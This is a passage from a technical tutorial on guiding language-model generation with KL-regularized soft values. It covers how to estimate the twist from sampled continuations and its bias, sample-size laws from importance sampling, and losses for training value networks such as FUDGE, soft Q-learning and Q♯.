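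The small differences in accuracy may come partly from the different way *Q♯* trains its guide, not only from the choice of value. *Q♯* uses a loss suited to 0/1 rewards and a second round of data collection. In the paper's tests, each of these changes added between 0.9 and 2 points.

We can also combine accuracy and KL into the objective J. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, soft-value guidance raises the expected reward by 0.093, but at β = 0.1 the KL penalty for a divergence of 2.65 is 0.265. If the reported divergences are for whole responses, both guides have a lower J than the unguided model in all four rows. Exact guidance of either kind can't have a lower J than the base model, so the drop must have another cause. Possible causes include errors in the learned values and the sampling procedure, which sharpened the token probabilities and removed unlikely tokens. The experiments therefore support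 the soft value as the better guide, but they don't show that the guided model is close to π*.

### Reasons to keep the mean value

The mean value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their mean values, which is not true of the soft value. Han and colleagues use this property to improve summaries in three respects at once. They train one network for each reward and add the weighted outputs during generation, so a user can change the weight of each reward without retraining.

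Adding the soft values of two rewards does not generally give the soft value of their sum. Suppose a second reward gives 1 to BD and 0 to BC, the opposite of the original reward after B. The two rewards sum to 1 for either continuation, so the soft value of their sum after B is 1. Their separate soft values are 0.819 and 0.899, which add up to 1.718. This total is too high because no continuation receives both rewards.

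The mean value also doesn't depend on β, so one network works at every strength of guidance. Zhou and colleagues get the same flexibility for the soft value by predicting the whole distribution of rewards.

A more recent argument for the mean value is that it is easier to learn. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) builds a guide for image generators by joining the first layers of a diffusion model to the last layers of a reward model. The paper introduces the soft value as the target but trains the guide to predict the mean value because training was more stable that way. It justifies this by noting that the two values agree to leading order in the scale of the reward, which is the earlier expansion without the variance term. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the approximation gets worse as the reward grows relative to β.

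## Estimating the soft value from sampled continuations

We can't list every continuation of a prefix in a real language model, but we can sample some of them. The log-mean-exp estimate of the soft value of a prefix s takes four steps:

1. Sample K continuations of s from the base model.
2. Score each of the K finished responses.
3. Average exp(r/β) over them, which gives an estimate of the twist.
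4. Take the logarithm and multiply by β.

In one line, with r₁, …, r_K as the sampled rewards,

V̂(s) = β log [ (1/K) Σ exp(rᵢ/β) ]

A small β can make the exponentials too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. At β = 0.001, a reward of 1 gives exp(1000). Software can avoid this by subtracting the highest sampled reward from all K rewards before step 3 and adding it back after step 4, which leaves the result unchanged.

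The procedure needs no training and works with any reward function. It gives the right answer with enough samples, but the number needed can range from a handful to many millions, depending on how widely the rewards vary relative to β.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

Each sampled continuation has weight w = exp(r/β). The average in step 3 is unbiased because each weight has mean ψ(s) by definition. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm in step 4 makes the log-mean-exp estimate too low on average unless all continuations earn the same reward.

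With K = 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the estimate is the sampled reward. After B in the example, the estimate therefore averages 0.40, B's mean value, while the soft value is 0.819.

For larger K, we can approximate the bias by writing the average weight as ψ(1 + e), where e is the relative error. Its average is zero and its variance is Var(w)/(Kψ²). For small e, log(1 + e) is approximately e − e²/2, so on average the estimate falls short of V by about

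β × Var(w) / (2Kψ²)

The relative variance of the weights is Var(w)/ψ². The typical random error of the estimate is about β√(Var(w)/(Kψ²)).

If the rewards vary little compared with β, the relative variance is close to Var(r)/β², and the average estimate is close to

M + (1 − 1/K) × Var(r)/(2β)

The previous section derived the bonus that the soft value gives prefixes with varied outcomes, Var(r)/(2β). An estimate from one sample includes none of this bonus, an estimate from two includes half, and an estimate from ten includes 90 percent. Sampling too few continuations therefore makes soft-value guidance behave more like mean guidance.

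The rewards after B vary a lot compared with β = 0.2, so the approximation is poor at small K:

| K | Average estimate | Shortfall | Shortfall from the formula | Chance of sampling no C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.419 | 0.145 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.574 | 0.245 | 0.073 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.720 | 0.099 | 0.036 | 13% |
| 8 | 0.790 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 1.7% |
| 16 | 0.808 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.03% |
| 64 | 0.816 | 0.002 | 0.002 | below 0.01% |

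The last column shows why the formula fails. When four continuations are sampled from B, there is a 13 percent chance that all four are D, and the estimated twist is then 1 instead of 59.97. The logarithm of 1/59.97 is −4.09, but the expansion e − e²/2 gives only −1.47. These complete misses alone lower the average estimate by 0.106. In the other 87 percent of cases, overestimates slightly outweigh underestimates, which reduces the total shortfall to 0.099. The formula becomes accurate only when complete misses are so rare that they hardly affect the average.

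The problem is worse with a hard constraint. If all K continuations are unacceptable, the estimated twist is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. This can happen for any K, so the expected value of the logarithm is also minus infinity.

### The effect on next-token probabilities

We could try to avoid the bias by using the estimated twists directly, without taking logarithms. But the next-token probabilities still need normalizing, and division is also nonlinear. At the first token of the example, A has a known weight of 0.7 × 20.09 = 14.06, so the estimated probability of B is

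0.3 × ψ̂(B) / (14.06 + 0.3 × ψ̂(B))

This curve flattens as ψ̂(B) rises. Overestimates therefore raise the probability of B less than equally large underestimates lower it, and the average is too low:

| Continuations of B | Average probability of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0.497 |
| 8 | 0.533 |
| 16 | 0.548 |
| Exact twist | 0.561 |

If the policy draws fresh continuations for each response, these averages are how often it chooses B. Individual estimates vary far more. With four continuations, the probability of B is 0.021 if none of them is C and 0.760 if all four are.

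A shortfall that is the same for every next token cancels in the softmax, so only differences in the shortfall between tokens do harm. Here A's reward is certain, so its estimate has no error, and all the variation is in B. The soft value and the mean value also disagree most in this situation. The section on generating text covers how these errors add up over a whole response.

### Normally distributed rewards

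Rewards of 0 or 1 are relatively easy to handle because the relative variance of the weights stays below (1 − p)/p however small β is, where p is the base model's probability of success. After B, this bound is 1.5, and the actual value at β = 0.2 is 1.45.

Scores from a reward model can be much harder. Suppose the rewards of the continuations follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. For any number t, the average of exp(t × r) is then exp(mt + s²t²/2). Setting t = 1/β gives the twist, and setting t = 2/β gives the average squared weight:

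ψ = exp(m/β + s²/(2β²))

E[w²] = exp(2m/β + 2s²/β²)

Dividing the second by the square of the first and subtracting 1 gives the relative variance:

Var(w)/ψ² = exp(s²/β²) − 1

This is about 1.7 when s equals β, 54 when s is twice β, and 8.9 million when s is four times β. Estimating the twist with a standard error of 10 percent takes 100 times these numbers of samples, or about 172, 5,400 and 889 million. The last case isn't extreme, since it arises when rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 and β is 0.05, the value in open-instruct.

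Bounding the reward helps only if the bound is small compared with β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the relative variance is at most about exp(1/β)/4, which is 37 at β = 0.2 and 121 million at β = 0.05. In the worst case, the reward is 1 in about one of every exp(1/β) continuations and 0 in the rest.

### The sample-size law

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution, the target, using samples from another. The variance gives a sample size that is sufficient but often much larger than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the required number of samples is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions, with the target as the first argument.

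This applies to the twist of s with the base model's continuations of s as the samples and the continuations under π* as the target. The ratio of the estimated twist to the true one is then the importance-sampling estimate of the number 1. By the theorem, if L is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of log(π*/π_ref) under π*, then exp(L + a few σ) samples suffice, and exp(L − a few σ) samples usually give an estimate that is far too low. For a tilted distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the reward under π*, divided by β.

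With normal rewards, tilting shifts the mean by s²/β and keeps the same standard deviation, so L is s²/(2β²) and σ is s/β:

| s/β | Relative variance | L | exp(L) | Average number of draws to match π*'s mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 54 | 2 | 7.4 | 44 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 8 | 2,981 | about 32,000 |

The last column is how many continuations we have to draw from the base model, on average, to see one at least as good as the average continuation under π*. In the last row, the average reward under π* is four standard deviations above the base model's mean.

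The relative variance is so much larger because it depends on even rarer outcomes. When s/β is 4, most of E[w²] comes from rewards about eight standard deviations above the mean, which π* itself hardly ever produces. By a rough calculation, a million samples would typically give an estimate of the twist that is about 20 percent too low, which lowers the estimated soft value by about 0.2β, even though the standard error is about 300 percent. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) makes the same comparison more generally and finds that a sample size based on KL can be arbitrarily more accurate than one based on variance.

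The law gives only orders of magnitude. After B, L is 0.856, so exp(L) is 2.4, but we saw that four samples still leave a large bias. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn that they did not try to find the best error bounds. With their bound, guaranteeing an average error of about 10 percent when s/β is 4 would take about 2 × 10¹³ samples.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the margin with an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The condition uses the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the proposal, where the response is drawn from the target. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if this ratio, divided by the number of samples, goes to zero in probability. When s/β is 4, about two thirds of the continuations under π* have ratios between 55 and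 163,000, so the number of samples should be well above 163,000.

For 0/1 rewards, L is at most log(1/p), so the law implies that we need about 1/p samples. The chance of missing every success with K samples is (1 − p)^K, and keeping it below 5 percent takes about 3/p samples. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts (p = 0.01), that is about 300 continuations.

The soft value is harder to estimate for longer responses if the reward depends on many choices. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the base distribution is 100 fair coin flips and the target is 100 flips that come up heads 70 percent of the time. Each flip contributes 0.082 to the KL, so L is 8.2 and the law gives about 3,700 samples, whereas a calculation based on the variance gives 2.8 million. With 200 flips, the law would give the square of 3,700, or about 14 million. The same reasoning suggests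 that the soft value becomes easier to estimate towards the end of a response, when fewer choices remain.

### Judging the sample size from the samples

We don't know L in advance, and estimating the error from the sampled weights is unreliable because their variance is small when the sample misses the important continuations. If all four sampled continuations of B are D, the weights are equal and the estimated standard error is zero, even though the estimate is wrong by a factor of 60.

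Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this flaw is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for easy and hard problems alike, at which the estimated variance will very probably fall below the tolerance. That sample size is enormous, but their coin example shows the effect at realistic sizes. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one sample to a million, even where the actual error was large.

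They propose a different test, which divides the largest weight in the sample by the sum of the weights, averages this share over repeated samples, and accepts the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. A large share means that one continuation determines the estimate. For four continuations of B, the average share is 0.60, so the test correctly rejects K = 4.

The test can still fail, and their counterexample closely resembles a hard mathematics problem. Suppose the base model finds the correct answer once in a million attempts and β is 0.05. The soft value is 0.31. A thousand samples will almost certainly all receive a reward of 0, so they have equal weights, the largest share is 0.001, and the test accepts an estimate of 0. No test that uses only sampled rewards can distinguish this problem from one that the base model never solves.

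### Using a larger β

Since the relative variance depends on the rewards divided by β, the simplest remedy is to raise β in the estimate. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a training method called A*-PO. For each training prompt, they sample eight responses from the base model and compute the log-mean-exp estimate of the whole prompt's soft value with a β of 0.5. They then train the policy on one new response per prompt, using a β of 0.001, by minimizing

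(β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − (r(y) − V̂))²

With the exact soft value for the same β, this loss is zero for every response when π is π*.

A larger β helps most on hard problems. Suppose the base model solves a problem 5 percent of the time. Eight samples contain no correct answer in 66 percent of cases, which has these effects:

| β in the estimate | True soft value | Average estimate from 8 samples |
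|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.336 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.110 |

The estimate at β = 0.5 is much closer to the true soft value for that β, but training at β = 0.001 requires a different soft value.

This mismatch doesn't change the average gradient as long as the responses come from the current policy. The gradient of the loss for a response y is 2β × (β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y) + V̂) × ∇log π(y). The average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own responses is zero, so V̂ drops out of the average gradient, and errors in it only add noise to training. Later updates on the same batch use responses from a slightly older policy, so V̂ can affect them more. In a next-token guide, however, errors in the soft value directly change the token probabilities.

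Brantley and colleagues tested the estimate's effect on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in competition mathematics. As they increased the number of samples per prompt from 1 to 32, the regression loss kept falling, while accuracy on the MATH500 test set improved but levelled off at about eight samples. Accuracy also improved as they lowered the estimate's β from infinity, which gives the mean reward, to 1/8. They suggest that an even smaller β could make the estimate too optimistic for the model to reach. The regression loss measures the estimate's accuracy only indirectly, because it also depends on how well the policy fits. They don't compare the eight-sample estimates with estimates from a much larger sample.

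The method matched the accuracy of PPO and GRPO while training up to twice as fast. In a test with long reasoning traces, training took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. So a rough estimate from eight samples was good enough for this purpose.

Their theory explains which prompts are difficult. Up to logarithmic factors, the error term in their analysis is proportional to

min(exp(1/β) − 1, 1/p) / √K

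where p is the lowest success rate of the base model on any prompt. At β = 0.2 and p = 0.05, the minimum is 20. The guaranteed gap between the trained policy and the optimum shrinks only with the fourth root of K, so halving that part of the guarantee takes 16 times as many samples.

One experiment removed every prompt whose sampled responses were all wrong. With eight samples per prompt, this cut training time by 28 percent and gave the highest accuracy of the runs compared. It also discards a problem with a 5 percent success rate about two times out of three, which makes sense if training on that problem would help little anyway.

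Using soft values for a larger β reduces random error but biases next-token guidance at β = 0.2. For example, the soft value of B at β = 0.5 is 0.634. Treating this as the value for β = 0.2 gives B a probability of 0.337 instead of 0.561, and more samples won't remove this error.

### Clipping the weights

Capping each weight at some maximum c also reduces the variance. This is equivalent to capping the reward at β log c, so the estimate converges to the exact soft value of the capped reward, not the original one. This can be an improvement if the highest scores come from errors in the reward model.

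If the high scores are genuine, clipping removes the most important part of the average. Capping the exponentiated reward at 50 after B, which is equivalent to capping the reward at 0.782, lowers the twist from 59.97 to 20.6 and the soft value from 0.819 to 0.605. That is almost the same as A's soft value, so the probability of B falls to 0.305, about what it is in the base model.

For normal rewards with s/β = 4, even a cap three standard deviations above the mean reduces the twist to 23 percent of its true value. Only about one in 740 continuations exceeds the cap, so the clipped estimate looks stable even though it converges to the wrong value.

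### Sampling from a better proposal

Rather than waiting for the base model to produce good continuations, we can sample from a proposal q that produces them more often. To correct for the change, we multiply each weight by the continuation's probability under the base model and divide by its probability under q:

w = exp(r/β) × π_ref / q

The average of these weights is still an unbiased estimate of the twist, as long as q can generate every continuation that the base model can. Zhao and colleagues point out that the estimate has zero variance if q is the target, because every weight then equals the normalizing constant.

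Suppose a proposal follows B with C 90 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. The weights are then 65.96 for C and 6 for D, and their mean under the proposal is still 59.97. The relative variance falls from 1.45 to 0.09. With four samples, the soft value estimate now averages 0.816, which is 0.003 too low instead of 0.099.

Sampling from a bad proposal can give a much noisier estimate than sampling from the base model. If q chooses C only 4 percent of the time, the relative variance is 23.5, about 16 times that of the base model. Beh and colleagues prove a general version of this for estimating the probability of a rare event. If the proposal produces the event far less often than the original distribution does, then at some sample sizes ordinary sampling works and sampling from the proposal fails. They also prove that if the KL divergence from the conditioned target to the proposal is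 D, the proposal produces the event with probability at least exp(−D), so a proposal with a small D produces the event often.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing a proposal by minimizing this same KL divergence, since it determines the sample size needed. For language models, a natural proposal is a tuned model, perhaps one trained with the same reward. We must then compute each continuation's probability under both models. The ratio of these probabilities is a product over tokens, so small differences per token can make the weights vary widely for long continuations, even if the rewards are similar.

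There is also less to gain when the event isn't rare. For normally distributed data and a particular kind of rare event, Beh and colleagues find that the optimal proposal works in many cases where ordinary sampling fails. But where both work, their calculations suggest that ordinary sampling may converge faster.

### Sharing samples between tokens

Estimating a value for every possible next token takes a lot of compute. Suppose we consider only 20 tokens at each step of a 1,000-token response and sample eight continuations for each. If each continuation averages 500 tokens, we generate 80 million tokens for one response.

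We can instead sample K continuations from the current prefix s and use them to estimate the weights of all the next tokens. The sum of w over the continuations that begin with token a, divided by K, is an unbiased estimate of π_ref(a | s) × ψ(sa), the weight we need for a. Sampling a token in proportion to these estimates is the same as picking one of the K continuations in proportion to its w and keeping its first token.

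Sharing continuations reduces the computation in the previous example by a factor of 20, but rare tokens get few samples or none. With four continuations from the start of the example, B doesn't appear in 24 percent of cases, and its estimated probability is then zero. Drawing separate continuations for B guarantees that it gets a value.

Reusing the chosen token's continuations for the next step biases the next estimate, because those continuations influenced the choice. Suppose we estimate B from a single continuation. The policy chooses B with probability 0.760 if that continuation is C and 0.021 if it is D. So when the policy has chosen B, the stored continuation is C 96 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, and reusing it would make the next estimate far too high on average.

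### Sharing samples between prompts

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, share rewards across the prompts in a training batch. Their method needs the current policy's expected reward on each prompt, which is a different quantity from the soft value. It starts from cached base-model responses and estimates the expected reward under π*, using

E*[r] = E[r × exp(r/β)] / E[exp(r/β)]

where both averages on the right are over the base model. This ratio is biased for the same reason as the next-token probabilities. After B the true value is 0.990, but four samples give 0.861 on average.

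During training, the method draws one new response per prompt. For each prompt, it takes a weighted average of the other prompts' rewards, giving more weight to prompts whose rewards have low variance. Apart from leaving out the prompt's own reward, the formula multiplies all the initial estimates by a common factor chosen to fit the new rewards. The method also selects β at each step to minimize the prediction error, and the selected β generally falls as the policy moves away from the base model.

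To measure accuracy, Gong and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model partway through training and took the average reward of 256 responses to each prompt as the reference value. Their estimates had a mean squared error 69 percent lower than that of REINFORCE++, which uses the batch's average reward for every prompt. The error was also lower than that of GRPO-type estimates from eight responses per prompt. This comparison counts only the new responses, not the cached ones, which also take compute to generate.

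A common factor can correct errors that all prompts share, such as those caused by general improvement in the policy, but it can't recover successes that the cached responses missed. If every cached response to a prompt fails, the initial estimate is zero, and the method falls back to that value.

### Potentials as control variates

A control variate reduces the noise in an estimate by subtracting a related quantity whose average we already know. Re and colleagues build control variates for language models from potentials, which are functions that assign a number to every prefix. The potential changes with each token the model generates. We can compute the average change at each step from the model's next-token probabilities, so we can replace the random change with its average.

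We can use this to estimate Z in the example. For the potential, we use rough guesses of 20 for ψ(A) and 50 for ψ(B), and the exact weights for finished responses. Averaging the guesses over the first token gives 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29. If the sampled response goes through A, we add the correction 20.09 − 20 = 0.09. If it goes through B, we average over C and D to get 59.97 and add 59.97 − 50 = 9.97. The estimate is therefore 29.09 with probability 0.7 and 38.97 with probability 0.3, so its average is exactly Z, or about 32.05.

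| Estimate of Z from one response | Standard deviation | Average soft value (true value 0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 43.6 | 0.540 |
| With the potential | 4.5 | 0.692 |

The logarithm still makes the soft value too low on average, but the bias nearly vanishes along with the variance.

The estimate of Z is unbiased for any fixed potential. The ideal potential is the average of the target function over continuations of each prefix. When the target function is exp(r/β), this average is the twist, so eliminating the variance would require the values we are trying to estimate. An approximate twist, such as the output of a trained predictor, can still remove much of the variance.

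A poor guess can make the estimate worse. If we used 200 for ψ(B), the estimate would be 74.09 for responses through A and −66.03 for responses through B. The average would still be right, but we couldn't take the logarithm of the negative estimate. Re and colleagues therefore scale the correction by a coefficient and derive the best one from the covariance between the plain estimate and the correction. With that coefficient, the variance is never higher than without the potential. To keep the result unbiased, they have to fit the coefficient and any learned potential on samples other than those used for the estimate.

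The measured gains from potentials depend strongly on the quantity being estimated. For KL divergence and similar sums over tokens, using simple potentials was equivalent to drawing up to 17 times as many samples. For the probability that a detector recognizes watermarked text, the median reduction in variance was 36 percent. In an experiment on rare events, learned potentials reduced the variance of an existing importance-sampling method by a median of 12 percent, which was still equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations. A reward for the whole response resembles the last two cases more than the first.

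The method must also evaluate the potential for every possible next token at every step. A network that outputs one number per token can do this in a single pass. Calling a reward model once for each possible last token, as we did for C and D, would be impractical with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

### Correcting the bias afterwards

The jackknife is a standard correction that uses the fact that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. We compute the estimate from all K samples, then recompute it K times, leaving out a different sample each time. The corrected value is K times the full estimate minus (K − 1) times the average of the leave-one-out estimates.

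After B, the correction raises the average at K = 4 from 0.720 to 0.878, which turns a shortfall of 0.099 into an excess of 0.059. At K = 8, it turns a shortfall of 0.029 into an excess of 0.026. The correction assumes that the 1/K formula is accurate, but we saw that this holds only for larger K, where the bias is already small.

No other correction can remove the bias with a fixed number of samples. For 0/1 rewards, the average of any estimate based on K samples is a polynomial in the success probability p, because the probability of each set of outcomes is a polynomial in p. The soft value, β log(1 + p × (exp(1/β) − 1)), isn't a polynomial in p, so no estimate can be unbiased for every p. When all four samples are D, any correction gives B the same estimate as a prefix that never earns a reward.

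### Bias in diffusion guidance

Researchers have directly tested the same problem in diffusion models and related image generators. These models guide generation with the gradient of log ψ, which measures how a small change to the current noisy image would affect its soft value. *Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of estimating this gradient from samples.

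The plug-in method differentiates the reward through the sampling process. The REINFORCE method takes a weighted average of the gradients of the samples' log-probabilities. In a test with a one-dimensional normal distribution and a reward equal to the sampled number, the plug-in estimate was unbiased, while the REINFORCE estimate had a large bias.

The REINFORCE bias is easy to see with one sample, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving only the gradient of the log-probability. That gradient averages to zero, so the estimate gives no guidance on average, whatever the reward. The plug-in method is unbiased in this test because changing the current state moves every possible endpoint by the same amount, so all samples give the same gradient. Takakura and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Dandapanthula and Boffi that the plug-in estimate is biased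 in general and that this bias makes guided generation worse.

Their own method follows the gradient of the mean value, which can be estimated without bias because it needs no logarithm or division. In their experiments, it consistently outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. However, an unbiased estimate of the mean value is a biased estimate of the soft value. The method is correct for an objective that improves the reward locally at each step, but the solution can differ from the optimum for the whole response, as explained in earlier sections.

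In *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their estimates with values from complete runs of a model that generates DNA sequences. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 50 steadily reduced the error. An alternative that scores a single predicted sequence remained biased even in the last stages of generation. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes the same choice for images: scoring one predicted image takes little compute but is biased, while averaging over complete runs takes a lot of compute and is noisy.

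Dou and colleagues use an estimate of the mean reward in place of the soft value, which they describe as especially suitable when β is small. But the expansion in the previous section shows that the two values agree when β is large, not when it is small. Dou and colleagues' measurements therefore support using more samples to estimate the mean reward, but they don't show how many samples the soft value needs at small β.

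## Training a model to predict the soft value

Sampling fresh continuations at every token is too slow for most uses. The earlier example took 80 million generated tokens for a single response. The developer can do most of this work before generation by sampling responses from the base model, recording their rewards, and training a network to predict the twist or soft value of a prefix. During generation, the network's predictions replace the samples.

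The network also pools data across prefixes. A long prefix almost never occurs twice, so most training prefixes have only one sampled continuation, and a log-mean-exp estimate from one sample is that sample's reward. But a network makes similar predictions for similar prefixes, so its output can approximate an average over many continuations. The training loss determines whether the output approximates the twist, the mean value or something else.

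### Scoring every next token at once

The next-token rule needs the twist ψ(sa) for every token a that could follow the prefix s. Zhou and colleagues compare two network designs for this. A Q-type network takes s and outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary, like a language model's logits, so a single pass covers every candidate token. A V-type network takes s together with one candidate token and outputs one number, so it has to process each candidate separately. The V-type was about one percentage point more accurate on their mathematics validation sets. They suggest this is because it has fewer parameters but does more computation for each token.

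*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) scores each candidate token separately and saves time by considering only the 200 tokens that are most likely under the base model. Every other token gets a probability of zero, no matter how high its twist is.

A developer can also attach a small output layer, or head, to the base model's last hidden state, the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), such a head took less than 5 percent of the base model's running time, and as little as 0.5 percent in some configurations. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* notes that a head has limited capacity, while a separate model requires two forward passes for each token.

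### Regression on the exponentiated reward

The most direct loss compares the prediction for a prefix with the exponentiated reward of one base-model continuation:

(ψ_θ(s) − exp(r/β))²

where θ stands for the network's weights. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the labels, which here is the twist. After B in the example, 40 percent of the labels are 148.41 and 60 percent are 1, so the best prediction is 59.97.

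The scale of the labels makes training difficult. Predicting 10 instead of 1 for BD gives the same loss as predicting 157.41 instead of 148.41 for BC, since both are off by 9. But the error for BD raises its predicted soft value from 0 to 0.46, while the error for BC raises its predicted soft value by only 0.01. The loss therefore puts too little weight on accuracy where the twist is small. At β = 0.05 the labels range from 1 to 485 million, so a few high-reward responses can determine almost the entire gradient.

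Taking logarithms of the labels before training would fix the scale, but the network would then predict the average of r/β. Multiplying that average by β would give the mean value, which is 0.4 after B, instead of the soft value, which is 0.819.

### Classifying eventual success

With a hard constraint, the twist is the probability that the finished response will be acceptable, so we can train a classifier to predict it. Yang and Klein label every prefix of a text with the outcome of the finished text, a = 1 for success and a = 0 for failure. They then minimize the cross-entropy

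−a × log p_θ(s) − (1 − a) × log(1 − p_θ(s))

which is lowest on average when p_θ(s) is the true probability of success. One text of 500 tokens gives 500 training examples, though they all share a label.

Because the labels describe the finished text, the classifier can favour tokens that help only by making a later success more likely. In one experiment, GPT-2 Medium had to complete rhyming couplets with exactly ten syllables in the second line. In a line that had to rhyme with "fear", the guided model wrote "pretty" after seven syllables, which left one syllable for "clear".

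To complete Shakespeare's couplets, Yang and Klein trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2, and added their log-probabilities during generation. Adding them is exact only if the three properties are independent given the prefix. Given the first line of the closing couplet from each of the 154 sonnets, the guided model met all three requirements 44 percent of the time, a fine-tuned model did so 21 percent of the time, and the base model never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45 percent of the time, which shows how narrow the automatic checker was.

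For rewards of 0 or 1, the formula ψ = 1 + p × (exp(1/β) − 1) converts the predicted probability p into a twist ψ. Other rewards with an upper limit need fractional labels, such as the imagined reviewer's acceptance probability, exp((r − r_max)/β), which is 0.135 for A, 1 for BC and 0.007 for BD. With these labels, the best prediction after B is 0.404, which is the twist divided by exp(r_max/β).

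Rare successes are a problem for this loss too. If one response in 10,000 succeeds, a network that always predicts nearly zero has a low loss, but guidance depends on telling 0.0001 from 0.0002. Yang and Klein didn't balance successes and failures in their training data, but thought balancing them would probably help. Balancing multiplies the predicted odds by a constant, so the developer has to reverse that change before using the prediction as a twist.

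### Consistency between successive tokens

The twist of a prefix is the base model's average of the twists one token later. Soft Q-learning trains the network to satisfy this recursion. In the version that Zhao and colleagues tested, the loss for an unfinished prefix is

(log ψ_θ(s) − log Σ π_ref(a | s) × ψ_θ(sa))²

and the loss for a finished response is (log ψ_θ(y) − r(y)/β)². Training treats the sum as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction for s.

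Working with logarithms keeps the numbers manageable. It causes no bias here because the loss computes the sum over the entire vocabulary instead of estimating it from samples. The prefixes can come from any source, since the target doesn't depend on how the stored response continued.

However, the reward enters only at the end, so a network that outputs 1 for every unfinished prefix is consistent until the last token. Training first corrects the predictions just before the end, then uses them to correct the ones before that, and so on. Early in training, most targets are therefore averages of wrong predictions. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, consider targets that look only one token ahead inappropriate when the reward model scores only finished responses. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through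 Direct Q-Function Optimization*, write that such targets are highly biased if the initial predictions are poor.

Both replace the one-token target with a λ-return, which is a weighted average of n-step targets for different n. An n-step target is the sum of any rewards over the next n tokens of a sampled response, minus the KL penalties on those tokens, plus the predicted value of the prefix reached. At λ = 0 the λ-return is the one-step target, and at λ = 1 it uses only the final reward and the penalties.

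Longer targets bring the reward back to early tokens much faster, but they estimate the value of the policy that generated the response. If that policy is still the base model, the average λ = 1 target after B is 0.4. This average approaches the soft value of 0.819 only as the policy approaches π*.

### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues propose a loss that compares distributions over prefixes. For each prefix length, they multiply the base model's probability of each prefix by its predicted twist, then normalize to get a predicted distribution. If the twists were exact, this would be the distribution of prefixes under π*. The loss is the KL divergence between the prefix distribution under π* and the predicted one, with π* as the first argument, summed over all lengths.

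One part of the loss's gradient raises log ψ_θ on prefixes drawn from π*, and the other lowers it on prefixes drawn from the predicted distribution. If the network in the example starts with a twist of 1 for both A and B, the predicted distribution is the base model's, which gives B a probability of 0.30. π* gives it 0.561, so the gradient pushes log ψ_θ(B) up with a strength of 0.261 and log ψ_θ(A) down by the same amount. The two parts balance when the twist of B is 2.99 times that of A, which is the true ratio. Multiplying the twists of all prefixes of a given length by the same constant changes neither the loss nor the next-token probabilities.

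This loss requires samples from π*, the distribution we want to sample from. If the base model produces acceptable responses often enough, rejection sampling provides exact samples, and the trained network then makes later generation faster. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues generate responses with the current twists and weight them by their true rewards. This works poorly if the current policy never produces good responses. They also have to approximate the second part of the gradient with weighted samples.

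A related method, SIXO, trains a classifier to predict whether a prefix was drawn from π* or from the base model. With equal numbers of each, the correct odds that a prefix came from π* are ψ(s)/Z, which is 1.87 for B. SIXO also needs samples from π*, but the samples it compares them with are exact because they come directly from the base model.

### Fitting the whole reward distribution

*Q♯* trains a network to predict the probability of each possible reward, not just the average reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, the network only has to predict the probability of success, so the loss is the same cross-entropy as in FUDGE. For other rewards, *Q♯* divides the range into bins and trains the network to predict which bin the final reward will fall into. The twist is the sum over bins of the predicted probability times exp(r/β), where r is the bin's reward.

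The predicted distribution doesn't depend on β, so a developer can choose β after training. But the same network can be accurate enough for one β and too inaccurate for another. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.001 to a reward of 1 after a prefix that in fact always earns 0. This error raises the predicted soft value from 0 to 0.03 at β = 0.2, and to 0.655 at β = 0.05, which is higher than the value of A, a response that earns 0.6 with certainty.

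Zhou and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal policy if the network can represent the true reward distribution. The amount of data it needs depends on how much exp(r/β) varies relative to its mean, which also determines the random error of the log-mean-exp estimate.

### The data loop in *Q♯*

A network trained only on the base model's responses can fit them well and still fail during generation, because guidance leads to prefixes that are rare in those responses. This problem is called distribution shift. In the example, the base model writes BC 12 percent of the time, but π* writes it 56 percent of the time. The difference is much larger for longer texts. On MATH with Llama 3.1, the guided policy in *Q♯* had a KL divergence of 8.69 from the base model. If that figure is for whole responses, a typical guided response is nearly 6,000 times less likely under the base model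 than under the guided policy.

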